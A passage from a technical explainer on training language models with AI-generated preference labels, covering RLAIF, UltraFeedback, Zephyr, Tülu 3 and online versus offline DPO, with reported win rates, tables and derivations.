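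The order of the summaries affected which one the model preferred. When the team swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To correct for this, the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. AI judges have other biases too, but position bias is easy to correct because swapping the order exposes it.

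With the best prompts, the AI labels matched the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% rate at which people labelling that dataset had agreed with one another, but it comes from pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which were probably easier. Agreement on summaries also depended heavily on the labeller's size. PaLM 2 S, the middle size, reached 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS only 62.7%.

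Lee and colleagues also tested whether asking the same judge repeatedly helps. They sampled 16 explanations for each pair, at several temperatures, and averaged the resulting labels. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suggest that random sampling produced worse explanations. Using 16 samples also did no better than using four, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. If random variation had caused most of the disagreement with people, the extra samples should have reduced it. This fits the rule of thumb that AI labels contain little noise and more bias.

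#### What the human raters preferred

Human raters compared the finished policies with each other and with the SFT baseline. On summaries, they preferred RLAIF to the baseline 71% of the time and RLHF to the baseline 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, and raters were about evenly split when they compared the two directly. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately, and RLAIF did clearly better than RLHF.

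| Human raters' verdicts | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: SFT | 64% | 64% |
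| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The length adjustment matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its value at equal lengths. On summaries, this removes more than half of each method's margin above a 50% win rate. Some of that margin may have been real, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Human and AI labels remain nearly tied after the adjustment because both policies' summaries had grown by about the same amount.

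The team also trained a summarization reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy that used only human labels in the same trial, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies. The team simply mixed the two kinds of labels, and later projects found better uses for a limited number of human labels.

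### Scoring answers directly during training

To avoid relying on a reward model that goes out of date, Lee and colleagues also tried *direct RLAIF*, which has no preference pairs and no reward model. The policy writes an answer, and the AI labeller rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives to each:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

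If the labeller splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the score is 7.5, which the team then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Every score applies to an answer that the current policy has just written, so the feedback is on-policy. But the labeller has to run throughout training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels the dataset once.

To save computing power, the team used PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. On summaries, raters preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF using the same small labeller. When raters compared the two methods with each other, they preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment.

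The direct version's advantage could come from scoring fresh answers, from removing the errors a reward model makes when it imitates the labeller, or from replacing comparisons with ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Ordinary RLAIF was also at a disadvantage because its reward model had been trained on other models' summaries, which never matched the policy's own, even at the start.

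Direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. The labeller and the starting policy in this test were the same checkpoint, so the model improved by training on its own ratings. One explanation is that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, for models as well as people.

### Whether AI labels can replace human ones

Lee and colleagues conclude that RLAIF is a viable alternative to RLHF that doesn't depend on human annotation. They estimate that an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. Their experiment supports the conclusion that RLAIF is viable for the tasks they tested, but several factors limit how far it generalizes.

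First, the study may have found a tie only because it was too small to detect a difference. It collected about 2,000 rating instances for all its evaluations. Even if all of them had gone into one comparison, the margin of error would have been roughly two percentage points either way, so human labels could be a few points better on any one task without the study showing it.

On held-out human labels for helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was right 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%. Lee and colleagues point out that this test favours the first model, since its training and test labels came from the same source. They conclude that reward-model accuracy is an imperfect guide to how good the final policy will be.

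Another possibility is that almost any reasonable labels would have improved a policy this small. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet policies trained on its labels beat the baseline nearly as often as those trained on PaLM 2 L's (68% against 71%, not a significant difference). Similar win rates against the baseline are therefore weak evidence about whose labels are better. Direct comparisons can be more sensitive. In one, raters preferred a policy trained with a better labelling prompt 59% of the time, though the prompt had raised agreement with human labels by only 1.9 points. The best evidence that AI and human labels were about equally useful is therefore the direct comparison in which raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time.

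The better result on harmlessness also needs caution. The harmless rate ignores whether an answer is useful, so a policy that refused every request could score 100%. The human labels were also a weak baseline, since they came from Anthropic's earlier project, where researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed. The overview *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in other work, where basic RLAIF raised harmlessness but sometimes made answers less correct. In response, Li and colleagues proposed a hybrid of human and AI feedback in 2024.

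The tasks were also narrow. Ordinary readers can judge a short summary of a Reddit post, and the internet has many examples of good and bad ones. None of the three tasks needed a specialist to find an error in code or a medical recommendation. Lee and colleagues say that in medicine, law and employment, the judgments of trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

#### Human judgment at second hand

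Even where AI labels do as well as human ones, people have shaped them. The labeller learned from text people wrote, including reviews, arguments and advice, and was then instruction-tuned to be useful to them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default for the same reason. In the version of Constitutional AI with step-by-step reasoning, the labels came from a model that Anthropic had already trained on human helpfulness comparisons, so human preferences had shaped the labeller quite directly.

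PaLM 2 had no such training with reinforcement learning, but Google's experiment still used human labels. For each task, Lee and colleagues tested labelling prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples and chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with the human ones. They needed far fewer human labels than RLHF did, but without any they could not have known which prompt to use or how good the labeller was.

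This doesn't undermine the practical case for AI labels. Once a good labeller exists, the human work behind it is already paid for, and each new label costs a few cents. But the experiment compares two ways of getting human judgment into a model, and because AI labelling draws mostly on judgments people had already made, the results can't show that a developer could have done without those judgments.

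The argument also suggests that AI labels should work worst on new kinds of tasks and on tasks where experts rarely write down their reasons, because the labeller has less human judgment to draw on. The same holds when people change their minds about what they want. Anthropic's crowdworkers had been rewarding evasive answers until someone noticed the result, decided it was wrong and wrote principles against them.

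## From UltraFeedback to Tülu 3: AI judges ranking answers from many models

Anthropic and Google used AI labels for a few kinds of text, such as harmless dialogue and summaries. In 2023, a group led from Tsinghua University extended them to the broad mix of questions and tasks people bring to chatbots. The group publicly released its dataset, UltraFeedback, and developers trained many open models on it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later updated the method for its Tülu 3 models, released in November 2024. In both projects, several models answer each prompt and a strong OpenAI model judges the answers.

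### How GPT-4 rated the answers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The prompts also included every question from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Each model also received a short instruction to favour some quality, such as honesty, which made the answers more varied. The pool held several sizes of the same model family because, if one family always wrote the better answers, a model trained on the data might learn to prefer that family's style. With Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in the pool, the same style appears in both good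 and bad answers.

GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. "Honesty" here means expressing doubt where the model doesn't know. To keep the ratings consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four answers at once and made it explain its ratings. GPT-4 also separately read the answers one at a time, wrote a critique of each and gave it an overall score.

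In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average across its four ratings is labeled as preferred. An answer rated 5, 4, 4 and 3 averages 4.0, so it is preferred to one rated 4, 4, 3 and 3, which averages 3.5. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, so the dataset could have had about 384,000 pairs. It has 340,025, presumably because many answers tied.

The averaged aspect ratings worked better than the overall score for training reward models. Cui and colleagues trained one model on each, using UltraFeedback plus three other preference datasets. Across four sets of human labels, the model trained with averaged ratings matched the labels 71.0% of the time, and the one trained with overall scores 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one set, where the two models scored 65.2% and 62.0%. One likely reason is that GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it rated the aspects, but saw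 each answer alone when it gave the overall score.

Rating answers may also produce different labels than asking directly which answer is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and direct rankings disagreed on 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. UltraFeedback therefore differs from a dataset such as Llama 2's in how the annotators judged answers, as well as in who the annotators were.

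### How well the ratings match human judgment

Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from test sets. They could declare a tie, so random guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average and with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Pairs of students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time, which fits the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy.

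The same study also found a consistent error in GPT-4's judgments on code, mathematics and logic questions, where it declared fewer ties than the students did and more losses for the team's own model. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the resulting win rates were close to the students', so GPT-4 had probably underrated the model's reasoning.

Averages can hide errors of this kind. On 266 of the pairs, GPT-4 gave the team's models an average win rate of 67.3%, close to the students' 64.3%. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students' on one of the three test sets and 15 points higher on another.

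GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it rated some of its own answers. The GPT models received the highest average ratings on all four aspects. They were probably the best models in the pool, but we can't tell from these ratings whether GPT-4 also favored answers written in its own style.

Cui and colleagues used their reward model to train an existing 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO. The model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks, again judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average score on question-answering benchmarks, where the correct answer is known, rose by only one point.

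### Zephyr: a small model trained without human labels

UltraFeedback became well known through Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the AI company Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the worst answer so that the pairs would be more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

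No Mistral model was in UltraFeedback's pool, so every answer was off-policy. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr got 7.34 and Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained on many human comparisons, got 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 won slightly more often, 92.7% of the time against Zephyr's 90.6%.

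The team also tested which stages mattered, with one pass through the data in each:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Imitating the best answers made the model worse, while learning from pairs improved its MT-Bench score. On AlpacaEval, the gain over plain SFT was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks. They also point out that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Because GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the benchmarks, Zephyr's scores partly measure how well it learned GPT-4's preferences.

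### Test questions in the training data

Cui and colleagues removed prompts from UltraFeedback that overlapped with three chat test sets, and they advised others to check the dataset for overlap with their own tests. UltraFeedback still included the TruthfulQA questions. Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, while the much larger Llama 2 chat model scored 44.9. Some of that lead may come from Zephyr's training on rated answers to the same questions.

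When Ai2 prepared UltraFeedback for Tülu 3, it removed the TruthfulQA questions. It also removed the ShareGPT prompts, because the users who posted those conversations had never agreed to their use in training. After all the filtering, 41,635 prompts remained, about two thirds of the original set. Ai2 also found that a public copy of ShareGPT overlapped with about 19% of the questions in AlpacaEval, so any project that trains on ShareGPT and tests on AlpacaEval needs to check for overlap.

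### Did the feedback help, or the stronger model behind it?

Zephyr's training used answers from GPT-3.5 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5, so the second stage may have helped simply because it was the first to use GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested this by using GPT-4 for the SFT answers as well as the labels.

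#### The experiment

They used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. In the usual pipeline, they first fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts; more SFT data had added little in a preliminary test. For each of the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared two answers, and they trained the model on the results with DPO. The alternative was SFT alone, using GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

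In each pair, one answer came from the model in training and the other from the teacher, which had also written the SFT answers. Pairs with two answers from the model in training are more common, but Sharma and colleagues found that they worked less well, and they wanted to give AI feedback its best chance. For the same reason, they tested each model on AlpacaEval with the judge and judging prompt that had produced its training labels.

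#### The results

Compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points in many cases, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well as AI feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the SFT stage before the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing beyond SFT alone. The team repeated the experiment with Claude instead of GPT-4 and got similar results.

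This need not conflict with Zephyr, where SFT on the top-rated answers did harm, because SFT on the best of four models' answers is quite different from SFT on GPT-4's answers throughout. UltraFeedback drew four models out of 17 for each prompt, so GPT-4 answered only about 24% of the prompts. For the rest, the top-rated answer came from a weaker model.

Sharma and colleagues explain their result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to the 80th percentile. Training on comparisons between its own answers also improves the student, but leaves it well below the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly any good answers.

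The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the solution of the KL-penalised objective shows why. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a good answer has a reward 0.4 higher than a mediocre one. Training then multiplies the good answer's probability relative to the mediocre one's by $e^{4}\approx 55$. If the student originally wrote the good answer 10,000 times less often, the good answer is still about 180 times rarer after training. A smaller $\beta$ would increase this factor, but in practice the policy would also exploit errors in the learned reward. In this account, feedback can overtake imitation once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher's.

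#### How far the result reaches

The choice of judge could favour either method. Testing with the judge that gave the labels should favour AI feedback, which trains the model to produce answers that judge rates highly. But if GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, the test also favours a model trained to copy GPT-4 directly. The Claude results don't settle this, since Claude may also rate its own style more highly. The overlap between ShareGPT and AlpacaEval could matter too, because SFT gives the model GPT-4's full answer to each training question, while the main feedback pipeline gives it only GPT-4's verdict.

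Imitation also requires a stronger model to imitate, which the developer of the best model doesn't have. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback. People who write answers in bulk often write mediocre ones but can recognise better ones, so their comparisons are more useful than their answers. An AI model, by contrast, can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one. Writing may even take less compute, because a judge has to read the prompt and both answers.

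#### Swapping the answers between two models

One part of the study bears on the other question, who should write the answers. To find out why Llama 7B had gained so little, the team trained it on pairs that contained Mistral 7B's answers in place of its own, and trained Mistral on Llama's pairs. The AlpacaEval win rates were:

| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
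|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Mistral did slightly worse when trained on Llama's answers, but Llama did slightly better when trained on Mistral's. If a model learned much better from its own answers, both should have done worse after the swap. The 2.6-point differences are only about as large as the sampling error, while the choice of base model made a difference of over 20 points. However, the swap changed only half of the data, because the other half of the answers came from the teacher in every case.

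### How Ai2 built the pairs for Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 3 from the Llama 3.1 base models, using SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the DPO stage, they kept UltraFeedback's general plan but replaced most of its parts.

The Tülu 3 team first chose the prompts. Some had already appeared in SFT, and others came from the same sources but were new to the model. A third group added a requirement that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

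Next, four models answered each prompt. The team drew them at random from a pool of 22 that included GPT-4o, several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and a few weak older ones such as Falcon 7B. For some prompts, they also used an answer from Tülu 3's own SFT model.

GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the four aspects used in UltraFeedback. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one, as in Zephyr.

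The final datasets, or mixes, for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were slightly different:

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | 8B mix | 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, "off-policy" | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, "on-policy" | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| Older SFT prompts with an added requirement | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| WildChat (real user conversations), with requirements | 10,792 | yes | yes |
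| WildChat, reused from SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat, new | 82,783 | no | yes |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Synthetic prompts with requirements | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The subset named "on-policy" makes up 7% of the 8B mix. The SFT model wrote only one of the two answers in each of its pairs, and another model wrote the other. The table doesn't show whether other subsets contain answers from the SFT model.

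The 19,890 synthetic pairs needed no judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one requirement, such as length, and then answered the easier version. That answer broke the original requirement, so it became the rejected answer in the pair. These pairs clearly improved the 8B model on IFEval, a test in which programs check whether answers meet such requirements. Similar synthetic pairs for mathematics and code did not improve results in those subjects.

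Ai2 could check the judge's choices with a program when the prompts had an added requirement. It generated more than 66,000 such pairs and kept the 26,000 or so whose chosen answer met the requirement. In the other pairs, roughly 60% of the total, the answer that GPT-4o had rated highest did not meet it. Perhaps all four answers often failed, or GPT-4o gave other qualities more weight. The filtered set raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks, so Ai2 used the unfiltered pairs.

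### What preference training added

DPO raised the 8B model's average over 12 benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, and the 70B model's from 72.6 to 76.2. The 8B model gained most on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, rising from 12.4 to 33.5. It also rose from 31.5 to 42.0 on MATH and from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval. Programs check the answers on both of these benchmarks, so the model had learned more than how to write answers an AI judge prefers. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2, and one coding score fell by about two points.

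A weak SFT teacher can't easily explain these gains. Ai2 kept existing SFT answers only if people or leading models had written them, and had GPT-4o write many of the others, so the teachers were about as strong as the judge. Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback added almost nothing under such conditions. But the two studies used different benchmarks, and the Tülu 3 data was larger and more varied, with some pairs built for particular skills. Ai2 also didn't run the decisive comparison, against more SFT on GPT-4o's answers to the DPO prompts. Still, the result shows that preference pairs can improve a model even after SFT on a strong teacher's answers.

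### Tests with the model's own answers

To test on-policy data, Lambert and colleagues built three datasets from one set of SFT prompts. In the first, other models wrote all the answers. In the second, an early 8B SFT model wrote one answer in every pair. The third combined the two so that each model contributed about the same number of answers. Adding the SFT model's answers gave a higher average score than using only off-policy data, possibly because DPO then acts on answers the model itself gives.

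This experiment is the basis for Tülu 3's claim for on-policy data, and it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. None of the three datasets had pairs in which the SFT model wrote both answers. The SFT model's answers may also have been mostly the rejected ones, since many models in the pool were stronger. If so, the benefit could come from showing the model its own mistakes next to better answers, rather than from ranking its own attempts. Ai2 later switched to pairs written entirely by other models in its recipe for Olmo 3.

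More fully on-policy training did not improve Tülu 3's results. The team tried online DPO on mathematics problems, with the current model writing both answers and a reward model choosing between them. Scores on grade-school problems hardly changed, and scores on MATH fell. Separately, the team compared DPO with PPO, which also trains on fresh answers. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 14 times as much computing time (28 hours on two machines against four hours on one). The team had not tuned the reward model for PPO, and it stopped work on online DPO after limited trials. A poor reward model could have cancelled any benefit of fresh answers.

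Rejection sampling also brought little improvement for the compute it required, though it worked much better when the candidates included the original SFT answer. Lambert and colleagues found that publicly available models often failed to pick the best answer, so poor judging may again have been the problem.

### Five judges, nearly the same result

For another test, five models labelled the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team ran DPO on each set of labels.

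| Judge | Average benchmark score after DPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

Ai2 chose GPT-4o as the judge partly because it was cheap and convenient. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, did practically as well, so developers who can't or won't use a closed model can use an open one with little loss in quality.

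The spread of 0.7 points is small, but the whole training stage also has a small effect in tests like this one. In a different experiment, the best DPO run on UltraFeedback raised an early SFT model from 55.7 to 57.3, so a difference of 0.7 between judges would be a sizable part of that 1.6-point gain. Some of the spread could be chance, since changing only the random seed in SFT moved an 8B model's average by up to 0.3 points. The test also included no human labels, and all five judges were language models, two from the Llama family and three from OpenAI, so they may share the same biases.

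The training settings mattered much more than the judge. That same early SFT model got slightly worse with ordinary DPO (55.2). The best run used a version of DPO that divides each answer's $h(y)$ by its length in tokens, written $|y|$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Judges tend to prefer long answers, and dividing by length should limit how strongly the model learns that preference. Even this version scored 57.3 after one pass through the data but only 53.4 after three, with the other settings unchanged. The result of comparing two datasets or two judges can therefore depend on which one the settings suit better.

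### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, so a developer can form several pairs from each prompt at no extra cost. Lambert and colleagues tried 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, all from the same 64,000 prompts. The largest set gave about the same average score as the smallest, and a few scores fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts improved several scores. A labeling budget is therefore better spent on more prompts with two answers each than on more answers per prompt.

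Prompts that had not already appeared in SFT also did slightly better than reused ones in a comparison of 100,000 of each from the same sources. But adding new WildChat prompts to a mix that already had the reused ones lowered the 8B model's average score by about 0.7 points, and Ai2 left the new ones out of the 8B mix.

Ai2 ran many such trials and chose its final mixes by their scores on its development benchmarks, so some of the winning margins may be due to luck. As a check, it held back a second set of benchmarks until the end. DPO also improved the average on that set, from 29.9 to 31.9 for the 8B model and from 41.0 to 44.4 for the 70B model.

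### Old datasets with new answers and new labels

Tülu 3's mix raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model compared with training on UltraFeedback. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the larger model gained more because it was already better than most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers. If so, a fixed public dataset becomes less useful as models improve, even if all its labels are correct.

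Tülu 3 also ran the prompts from UltraFeedback, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and MultiPref through its own pipeline, with new answers from its current pool of models and new ratings from GPT-4o. Each regenerated dataset beat the original. Since people had labelled HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a reader could take this as evidence that GPT-4o's labels are better than human ones.

The experiment can't support that, because it replaced both the answers and the labels. The new answers came from newer and mostly stronger models, which could account for the whole improvement. UltraFeedback's result supports this explanation. GPT-4 had supplied its original labels, so its gain can't have come from replacing people with AI. To compare the labellers, Ai2 would have had to keep HelpSteer2's original answers and relabel them with GPT-4o.

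## Controlled comparisons: do a model's own answers make better training pairs?

Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39, 0.007 and 0.003. A labeller compares A with B and prefers B. If training then makes B four times as likely relative to A, and the two keep their combined 99%, B rises from 39% to more than 71% of the policy's answers. If the labeller instead compares C with D and prefers C, the same fourfold change raises C from 0.7% to 0.9% and leaves A and B as common as before.

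Comparing C with D also doesn't determine what their combined probability should be. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it stays the same if both become ten times more or less likely.

The basic argument for on-policy data is that pairs of the policy's own answers usually contain the useful comparison. When two answers drawn from this policy differ, they are A and B about 96% of the time. If other models write the answers, the pair may well be C and D.

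The argument treats the four answers as separate, but a language model produces all of them with the same parameters. If C is polite and D is rude, training on that pair may make the model more polite in general, and so shift it from A to B if B is more polite than A.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which training on comparisons between two answers greatly raises the probability of a third. Of the three answers, the first has only one feature, the third has only a second feature, and the middle one has half of each. Their true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two reward weights in an order that contradicts its conclusion, so they are swapped here.) The policy starts with a probability of one third for each answer, and the data compares only the first with the middle one. From those comparisons the model can learn that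 the second feature is worth more. With $\beta=1$, the best policy then gives the third answer 99% of the time, although nobody labelled it. The middle answer falls from 33% to 1%, even though it won nearly all its comparisons.

Song and colleagues also simulated DPO on 100 answers that shared 16 features. Training used pairs from only 50 of the answers, yet it raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among those 50. In another simulation the answers shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers whether they were good or bad. How much a model learns from C and D therefore depends on how well the training generalizes to A and B, which can only be determined by experiments on real models.

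### The weight of an unlikely pair

The derivative of DPO's loss shows how the method treats unlikely answers. Write $m$ for $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$, the amount by which training has widened the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and the slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out:

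$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the step. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so the factor is $\beta/2$ for every pair, however unlikely its answers are.

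Suppose each answer in the four-answer example has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability. The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ is then $1-\pi(y)$ for the answer's own score and $-\pi(k)$ for the score of any other answer $k$. When we subtract the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's, all the probabilities cancel, leaving $+1$ for the chosen answer's score and $-1$ for the rejected answer's. The result is the same for C and D as for A and B.

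At the start of DPO training, the gradients from off-policy data do not vanish, contrary to some 2026 papers that blame vanishing gradients for its poor performance. In a real model, unlikely answers can even produce larger gradients than likely ones, because the gradient for a token's own score is one minus the token's probability. That gradient is 0.99 for a token the model gives 1% of the time and 0.01 for one it gives 99% of the time.

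The push does weaken once the model has learned a pair, but this happens with on-policy pairs too. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as $m$ rises from 0 to about 22, and small changes in the probabilities of a few hundred tokens can add up to that.

The claim correctly describes the gradient of the average reward, which reinforcement learning follows. In that gradient, each answer's contribution is multiplied by $\pi(y\mid x)$, so C and D hardly count. DPO has no such factor, so it pushes just as hard on a pair that barely affects the model's behaviour, and much of that push may be wasted.

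One remedy is weighted preference optimization (WPO), which puts the factor back by multiplying the loss on each pair by a weight that grows with the current policy's probability of the two answers. This makes an old dataset behave more like on-policy data. With raw probabilities as weights, the pair of A and B would count about 11,000 times as much as the pair of C and D. Raw probabilities become vanishingly small over hundreds of tokens, so a usable weight has to average over the tokens. Reweighting also can't add missing comparisons, so if the dataset holds only C and D, a low weight only makes the model learn less.

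There is some evidence that likelihood under the model is not the best criterion for selecting pairs. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs and ran DPO on them. Keeping the pairs with the highest-scoring answers worked better than keeping those the model was most likely to write, except at 50%.

### Online and offline training from the same labels

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training that started from the same preferences. They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They used a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel all the pairs, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and to evaluate the finished policies.

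Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training first used them to train a smaller "proxy" preference model. At each step, the policy then wrote two new answers and the proxy chose between them. Both methods used IPO, which is similar to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ instead of an ever larger one. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

On all four datasets, the best policies from online training were better than the best from offline training, and online policies were generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Offline training did worse even though the team tried many settings for it and only one for online training. It also had better labels, because it learned directly from the gold model, while online training learned from an imitation of that model.

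This is surprising because the online arm got no new information about the gold model's preferences. It only applied the old information to new answers, and the proxy became less accurate as the policy changed, which Meta also found with Llama 2's reward models.

Tang and colleagues used no human raters in their evaluation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had human raters compare versions of PaLM 2 XS trained online and offline. The online versions were trained with online AI feedback (OAIF), with the much larger PaLM 2 L as the judge, and the offline versions were trained on an existing dataset. The team tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss for preference pairs.

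| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The samples were probably small (the figures in the first row are consistent with 91 prompts), but the margins are far too wide to be due to chance. Offline DPO did worse partly because it overfitted. Its win rate on summaries, as judged by another AI model, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

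The experiment can't show that the policy's own answers caused the improvement, because the labeller changed too, from people for the offline pairs to PaLM 2 L for the online ones. Guo and colleagues also had raters choose among summaries from four policies. The raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties. RLHF and RLAIF also train on fresh answers, yet they did no better than offline DPO. Their reward models were trained on older answers, whereas in online DPO a strong judge labels each new pair. Online DPO's lead may therefore come as much from the judge's labels as from the use of fresh answers.

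### Testing the explanations for the gap

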